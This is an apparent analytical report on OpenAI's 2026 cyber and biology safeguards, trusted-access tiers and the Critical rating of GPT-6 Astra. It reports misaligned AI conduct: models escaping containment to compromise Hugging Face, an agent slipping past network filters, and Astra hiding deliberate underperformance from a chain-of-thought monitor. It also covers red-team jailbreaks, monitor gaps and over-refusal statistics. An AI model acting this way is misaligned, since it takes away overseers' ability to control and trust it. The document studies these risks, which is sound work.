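Even a very good classifier can flag mostly innocent requests when attackers are rare. In an illustrative case, users make 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would miss one malicious request and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. About 1% of the flagged requests would be malicious.

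Heidecke told Axios in June 2025 that "99% or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". He also said human reviewers would have to spot any harmful use that automatic detection missed, and do so in time to prevent the harm. In the example, a classifier with perfect recall would catch the last malicious request, but the reviewers would still have 10,000 false alarms to check.

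A second monitor helps by clearing false alarms. If it correctly cleared 95% of them, about 500 would remain, which a team of experts could plausibly read. But any malicious request it cleared by mistake would also get through.

None of OpenAI's published recall figures is near 100%. Its case for releasing the models depends on the claim that an attacker needs many answers and will probably lose their account before getting them all. That claim is reasonable as long as nobody has a reliable universal jailbreak.

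### What outside attackers found

OpenAI pays red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and gives government institutes early access. The table lists the most serious findings from the system cards.

| Model | Who attacked | What they found | Position at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (biology) | AISI | One jailbreak past every layer | OpenAI was still patching it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (cyber) | Paid red-teamers, 1,375 hours | 6 universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones | OpenAI planned to fix them later |
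| GPT-5.3-Codex (cyber) | AISI, about 10 hours | One universal jailbreak, which needed repeated tries | No specific fix reported |
| GPT-5.5 (cyber) | AISI, six hours | One universal jailbreak | OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the result |
| GPT-5.6 (cyber) | AISI, several rounds | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to fix each one, and AISI expected to find more |

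The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI gave AISI, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that this setup blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside red-teamers had found and verified. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* cites the episode as more proof that jailbreaks remain a serious weakness even in the most capable models.

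The biology safeguards have held up better. For GPT-5, 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate campaign, fewer than 1% of 28,367 attempts succeeded against the model. OpenAI checked 60 of the successes and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 and the other two were grading errors.

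Persistent experts could still get GPT-5.5 itself to give dangerous biological answers. The second monitor identified the important cases, and OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all the serious cases the company had verified. SecureBio found that the model reliably recognized and refused high-risk requests. However, SecureBio didn't systematically test jailbreaks and remained unsure whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

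An attack would be somewhat harder for an outsider than these hours suggest. AISI had information that ordinary attackers lack, such as the monitor's reasoning in its GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 tests. A real attacker would also risk losing an account with every failed attempt. Still, *Risky Business*, an assessment by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), seems right to call OpenAI's early biology safeguards commendable and to add that the real test is how they perform.

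### The bounty

OpenAI also offers a reward for finding universal jailbreaks in biology. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions, if the attempt didn't set off the moderation system.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which under the April terms covered all prompts, answers and findings. Secrecy is sensible for a working jailbreak, but it also means the public learns whether anyone has succeeded only if OpenAI announces it.

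### What changed with GPT-5.6

OpenAI's main technical addition in July was a set of "activation classifiers" for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. These classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for patterns that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content. If they detect one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Luna, the smallest model, has only the older kind of monitoring.

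OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the extra blocks affect innocent users, so the safeguards may not prevent ten times more harm.

OpenAI also expanded its testing, using over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, roughly equivalent to running one A100 chip for 80 years. The best jailbreak it found let the model complete 83% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test with the safeguards off, 10% with them on, and none after OpenAI added further protections. Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked the system for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

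The zero applies to one known attack. AISI kept finding new attacks, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI no longer aims to eliminate universal jailbreaks. It wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that some probably exist for any model, and that its goal is to make them hard to find and to fix them quickly.

### The burden on legitimate users

One objection is that these safeguards mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. The false alarms support this, as does OpenAI's conclusion in March 2026 that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology after all. By then, researchers had worked under the High restrictions on that model for months.

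OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards create friction for users. In 2025 it wrote that its default for the public would "intentionally err on the side of caution", and that vetted institutions would get more helpful models. In July 2026 it let users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry blocked requests on a less capable model, and it promised to keep reducing the friction.

OpenAI has also reduced unnecessary refusals. On a test of harmless advanced biology requests, GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided needless refusals 69.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.9%. But this test covers only the model's own refusals, and a monitor can still block a harmless answer. In July, OpenAI made the monitors stricter but didn't publish a comparable figure for them.

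The caution seems justified for hands-on work with dangerous biological agents, because a mistake could kill many people and most of the affected researchers belong to institutions that can apply for access. The case for caution is less clear in cybersecurity, because blocking a request may leave a real flaw unrepaired. In both fields, the restrictions are likely to burden independent researchers and students most, since they may find it harder to prove who they are and why they are asking.

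### Models that anyone can download

Another objection is that OpenAI's safeguards don't stop an attacker from using an open-weight model of similar ability. OpenAI largely concedes this, as Altman did in April. It wrote in 2025 that "not all organizations will take the same precautions" and called for screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of new pathogens and stronger infrastructure. In its June 2026 biodefense plan, OpenAI argued that as these capabilities spread, societies need to use them to build resilience faster than the risk grows, and proposed giving them to trusted public institutions first. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes work on diagnostics, preparedness and response. On cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in February that it expected powerful capabilities to spread rapidly and that helping defenders would become centrally important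 in the medium term.

So the safeguards can at best give defenders more time to prepare. That time is probably more useful in cybersecurity, where a defender with a better model can find and repair a flaw within days. Detection networks and new treatments for pathogens take much longer to develop, so a lead of a few months may not be enough.

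## Who may use the most capable cyber and biology models?

OpenAI releases its most capable models on two tracks. The public gets the main models with all the safeguards on. Through what OpenAI calls trusted access, people and organizations it has vetted can get versions that refuse less, or specialized models that the public can't use. By November 2026, an individual with an ID document, a paid account and a hardware security key could apply for the lower of the two cybersecurity tiers. The strongest cyber models and the GPT-Rosalind biology models were open only to approved institutions.

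### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the cyber program on 5 February 2026, with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Attackers and defenders often make the same requests, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its restrictions had caused friction for people doing honest work. It offered to reduce that friction for users who verified their identity. Research teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. The rules still prohibited vetted users from stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

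The expansion on 14 April came eight days after Altman suggested giving trusted defenders the strongest models first. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also analyze compiled software (programs in the form that computers run) for malware and flaws without the source code. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was preparing for "increasingly more capable models from OpenAI over the next few months". It released GPT-5.5 nine days after the expansion.

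OpenAI also predicted in April that versions of its existing safeguards would be enough for its next general models, but that deliberately permissive models would need tighter control. It therefore first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of security vendors, organizations and researchers. US government agencies were not among them at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By the Washington demonstration a week later, agencies could apply through the same vetting process as companies.

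GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the company illustrated the three levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

- Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for the flaw.
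- GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the attack, but refused to run it against a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live sites and tried it out on a local test server.

This preview differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, rather than in capability, and OpenAI still recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most security work. OpenAI released a full version on 22 June with its *Daybreak* (2026) announcement. In August, it went further with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits. It rated the model High but not Critical.

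### What the cyber tiers unlock

In August, OpenAI also reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. This is how access stood in November:

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The public | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, for work such as malware analysis and checking patches |
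| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on more general models, including Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorized attacks on systems and exploit development |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations with separate approval | The newest specialized model, released on 5 November |

Blue and Red access differ greatly for the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out requests involving advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue removes the monitoring system that blocks cyber requests, but Sol's training still makes it refuse nearly all requests of this kind. Blue therefore mostly helps people whose ordinary defensive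 work the monitoring system would have interrupted.

Only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. An authorized tester might need this to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use the same code. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the malicious activities its safeguards would still block for vetted users. At the Red tier, that protection depends heavily on whether OpenAI has chosen the right customers.

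Individuals apply with a government ID. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI runs the process through the verification company Persona and also uses know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Organizations go through a Persona business check and then OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires Red customers to enforce single sign-on and, by default, limits GPT-6 Cyber to API requests from approved IP addresses.

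Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator has to turn them on for particular people or projects.

### Access to the biology models

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April, two days after the cyber expansion, and limited it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the customers. At the time, researchers were warning that models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the most sensitive data.

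To qualify, an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good safety oversight, and control who uses the model. OpenAI's *Request access* form details the last two conditions. The organization needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It may give access only to people with an approved need, and must withdraw that access promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check.

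OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June under similar conditions, with an additional route for selected government bodies working on biodefense and public health. In the system card, OpenAI describes trusted access as the model's primary safeguard. The model runs without the automated monitors that block dangerous answers in real time on OpenAI's public flagship models. OpenAI instead checks for misuse afterward, using classifiers, information from customers and, where available, specialist review, and it can narrow or revoke access. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it keeps the cyber refusals trained into GPT-5.5.

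Dropping the real-time monitors considerably loosens the safeguards, because in OpenAI's tests the monitors stopped most of the unsafe answers that GPT-5.5's training had failed to prevent. Vetting has to make up for that loss, so it matters a lot whether an approved institution actually supervises its users.

OpenAI later divided access into more levels. On 11 September, it opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, there are now two tiers:

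- Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with stricter monitoring than Research.
- Research includes a version of the 5.5 model for frontier biology and, for a limited set of organizations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

Labs at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan, which doesn't include the API. Another program serves organizations that only need OpenAI's general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

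None of these routes is open to an independent biologist, whereas an independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue. This difference is probably justified, because many people look for software flaws alone on their own computers, while hands-on work with dangerous agents normally requires an institution with a suitable laboratory.

### Anthropic's shorter list

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's alternative was to set objective criteria, automate the checks over time and admit anyone who passed.

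Chris Lehane's point about local water utilities is the best practical argument for OpenAI's approach. An attacker can choose a weakly defended target, and a list of 40 organizations leaves out nearly all small operators. Those operators can't count on the listed organizations to protect them. Axios reported that most companies with access to either developer's model were using it to find flaws in their own internal systems. A large software maker on the list would pass its fixes on to customers, but they wouldn't help with a utility's badly configured network or a program that nobody maintains.

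Access alone may not help a water utility much, though. These models need a lot of computing power, and Axios pointed out in April that not everyone would be willing to pay for it. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to groups that include local governments, infrastructure operators and community banks, according to its *Daybreak* page. A utility also needs someone who can assess what the model finds and make repairs. An outside security firm can't use its own Daybreak access to do this for a client, because OpenAI limits that access to internal work and directs such firms to a separate partner program.

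The main argument for a short list is that each additional user might be dishonest or lose control of an account. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then about 4% with 40 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. The real difference is smaller, because each of Anthropic's 40 organizations may have many users, but a program for thousands of people should expect some thefts. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a stolen account unlocks, so OpenAI has good reason to be much stricter with Red than with Blue.

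The two companies' approaches were also closer than their public statements suggested. In his blog post *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026) observed that users still had to fill in an extra application form to get OpenAI's best security tools, which he didn't find particularly different from Anthropic's program. OpenAI was also giving generous access to a weaker model, since GPT-5.4 had never completed the simulated corporate attack that Mythos Preview sometimes finished.

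GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison because it performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. OpenAI released it to the public, relying on safeguards that AISI had got past in six hours, while Anthropic had withheld its model from public release. The companies' real disagreement in April was over whether such safeguards were good enough for a public release.

For its specialized models, OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's practice. Individuals can't apply for Red, and OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

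### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict even the ordinary, safeguarded version of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* says the request came from the two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. According to Axios, it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

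On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but in an internal memo quoted by The Decoder, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

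OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High and judged it to be below Critical, so the Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before release. The framework doesn't limit the number of customers or require government approval. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was pairing stronger safeguards with a phased release because test thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected a limit of around 20 partners or government approval of each customer.

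It's debatable how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was. An executive order signed in June told agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to new models, for up to 30 days before broader release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But that same month, the White House had ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. According to The Information, Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

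Altman wrote in the memo that OpenAI had told the government the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", and that the company would work toward a more sustainable approach. OpenAI publicly objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI made all three models generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That is a short delay for a model with so much hacking ability, and it gave officials time for further testing. Altman's objection is stronger as a point about precedent. Officials who approve customers one by one, without published criteria, are picking winners and losers, which is what Matin objected to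 in April.

### What vetting can and can't prevent

Vetting probably deters casual misuse well, because a person who has shown OpenAI a passport and accepted legal terms can expect the company to know whom to investigate. It works less well against someone with a clean record and bad intentions, who would also face fewer obstacles after approval. With Daybreak Blue, a jailbreak has to get past only the model's own training, because OpenAI has removed the system that would otherwise block the answer.

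An identity check also doesn't show who owns the target. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, the request simply named a web address, and the model built the attack tool. OpenAI requires customers to attest that their work is authorized and monitors for misuse, but it may not discover a false attestation until after an attack.

Stolen accounts are an obvious weakness, and OpenAI has repeatedly tightened its account security rules. From 1 June, it required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on protection against phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). In August, it announced that all individual members would need a physical security key from 1 September, a deadline it later moved to 1 October for existing users. Members without a key return to standard access. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, reported that OpenAI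 was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A physical key protects well against phishing, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or malware on a computer where the user has already logged in.

OpenAI may also see less of what some customers do. In April, it warned that it might limit permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it has less insight into the user and the purpose of a request. Four months later, it made both Daybreak tiers available through Amazon's cloud service (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Customers there still need OpenAI's approval, but approval doesn't restore the visibility OpenAI was worried about.

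Vetting users also does not protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. By then, its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said the incident did not involve GPT-5.6-Cyber. It advises Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

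It's hard to tell how often the vetting fails. In its main posts about the program from February to August, OpenAI didn't report how many applicants it had rejected, how many accounts it had banned or whether anyone had stolen one. The burden on defenders is better documented. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Even approved researchers had complained to OpenAI about persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. The security firm SpecterOps, an early customer for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the new model had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its own announcement, but it gives some idea of what defenders without access might be missing.

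Volunteers who maintain open-source software may be among those worst served by restricted access. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that it gives large companies a head start but leaves independent maintainers subject to automated searches for flaws in their code. OpenAI has tried to help by supplying fixes. It reports that its project with the security firm Trail of Bits has covered 65 open-source codebases and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. Projects can therefore benefit without their maintainers passing the vetting themselves. But 65 codebases are a tiny fraction of the open-source software in use, and other projects will have to cope with whatever flaws attackers find once similar models are widely available.

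## What happened when a later model reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had earlier delayed parts of the model's development, but it doesn't appear to have ever stopped all work on it. A security incident involving other models had prompted some of the slowdown before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical.

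| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in Astra and pauses some internal work |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
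| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an account of how it manages risk from training to release |

### The July incident and the August finding

During internal cybersecurity testing in July, OpenAI models got out of their isolated test environment and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

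OpenAI responded by pausing certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and feedback. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources toward safety.

Separately, after several days of strong test results from Astra in coding and cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned to have government agencies and some safety organizations test the model.

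On 18 August, OpenAI said its monitoring had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not covered all training and other model use involving tools. It estimated that the expanded system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. OpenAI's largest planned RL run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

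### The evidence for the rating

The most direct evidence came from two experiments, one on a browser and one on an operating system, both widely used and well defended. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from suggesting ideas or steering the research.

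In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and chain them into an attack that could run commands on the computer outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then realized that their test version lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

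These results are a clear advance on GPT-5.5, which had not built a complete exploit against any hardened target in OpenAI's earlier campaigns, even when people redirected it.

Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests. Irregular, the outside security company, ran the last two in this table:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function, with four tries each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
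| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 software targets, nearly all through zero-days | 1 | 10 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated because the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another known flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

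According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra scored lower on ExploitGym, which tests a model's ability to turn known flaws into working attacks, at 42.4%.

### Does the evidence fit the definition?

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems on its own or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal. OpenAI didn't specify which condition Astra met, but most of the published evidence concerns the first.

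The evidence is strongest that Astra can work without people. OpenAI designed the two expert-led tests to measure this, and the request to adapt the browser attack gave Astra no technical help. However, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the rating refers to attacks "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly lower bar than "without human intervention".

It's less clear that Astra could attack "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described full attacks on one browser and one operating system, along with the zero-days in V8 and the targets in Sandbox Bench. Irregular reported that Astra found severe zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let anyone read and change data in a widely used database system without logging in. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

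The best evidence on the second condition is Astra's 59% average success rate in Irregular's long scenarios, 32 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra showed no sign of progress at evading defenses, where it scored 52%, about the same as every model Irregular had tested since February.

The Critical rating seems right to me, although a strict reader could argue that OpenAI had shown the capability against only a few hardened systems rather than many. An attack on a popular browser or operating system could affect a huge number of critical systems that run it. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prefer a High rating, which would have involved fewer restrictions.

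### What OpenAI required at each stage

OpenAI wanted safeguards against a person using Astra for an attack and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody requested. The second danger exists even if the model never leaves the company.

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Training and testing | Isolated environments for code the model writes; network barriers that a single break-in can't defeat; encryption and tighter access controls for saved versions of the model; monitoring of all tool use |
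| Use by staff | Alignment tests that the model has to pass first; a period of restricted use before wider use as a coding agent; the same monitoring |
| Public release | Stronger refusal training; stricter limits for accounts that look risky; misuse monitors; a new monitor for unauthorized actions by the model; limited access to advanced cyber capabilities |

Under the August rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they have to pause the activity.

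For the public release, OpenAI built on its existing protections against misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of difficult cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. The company added protections against them.

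The monitor for unauthorized actions was new to OpenAI's public products. It examines Astra's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering), and it can pause or end a task. It runs alongside Astra and doesn't approve each step in advance, so Astra could do some harm before the monitor intervenes. Its coverage also has gaps. For example, it can flag some API requests but can't automatically pause them.

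OpenAI also tried to test whether Astra would repeat the behavior behind the July incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around an incident it already knew about. On 9 September, it updated the system card to clarify that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

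A more serious weakness is that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its chain of thought reveals. OpenAI told both models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. If Astra tried to underperform secretly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

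The UK's AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra could succeed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasized that the company had mostly seen evasion when it told the model to evade. The company had found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These findings make the weakness less alarming for Astra, but monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI relies on at the Critical level, and the trend is in the wrong direction.

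### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the framework, OpenAI has to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July.

OpenAI halted only some of Astra's development in August. By 18 August, some training and evaluations were running under the new controls while others remained paused. But the company had not yet formally found that Astra was Critical. When it did, on 1 September, it had already put new safety and security requirements in place. The framework's wording also ties the halt to *specifying* a standard, which OpenAI could in principle do in a day. OpenAI went further by keeping workloads paused until they complied.

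OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the rule reasonably well from 7 August onward. The period before that is harder to defend. Astra had its abilities before OpenAI reached its conclusion, so some of its earlier development probably took place under the weaker controls and incomplete monitoring. Nobody outside the company can tell how long that lasted. A rule that depends on test results can't protect work done before the tests, so OpenAI would need to test models more often during training to close this gap.

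Outsiders also can't verify that the new controls met a Critical standard. OpenAI described the kinds of controls it used and gave examples, but its announcements include no measurable requirements to check them against.

### What changed for users

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the new monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

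The limits affect security work much more. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate efforts to fix vulnerabilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Defenders use these demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

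OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then extend advanced cyber work to Daybreak Blue members. By November, Astra with fewer refusals was part of Daybreak Red instead, so individual defenders could get reduced refusals only on other models. One of these was GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 22 September.

### The September pause and the withheld model

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

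That delay was much longer than the 30 minutes the August rules allowed for serious alerts, though OpenAI may have put this alert in a less urgent class. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* called the problem a failed kill switch.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This one also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so, and that assumption held.

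KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that this was OpenAI's second pause in three months. It lasted until 1 October, while OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of its network. Later that month, the company announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

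On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) explained in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior.

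In August, OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra despite a Critical rating because it judged the safeguards sufficient. It later held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, and it didn't mention a new capability level in its public explanation.

### The November account and GPT-6.2 Astra

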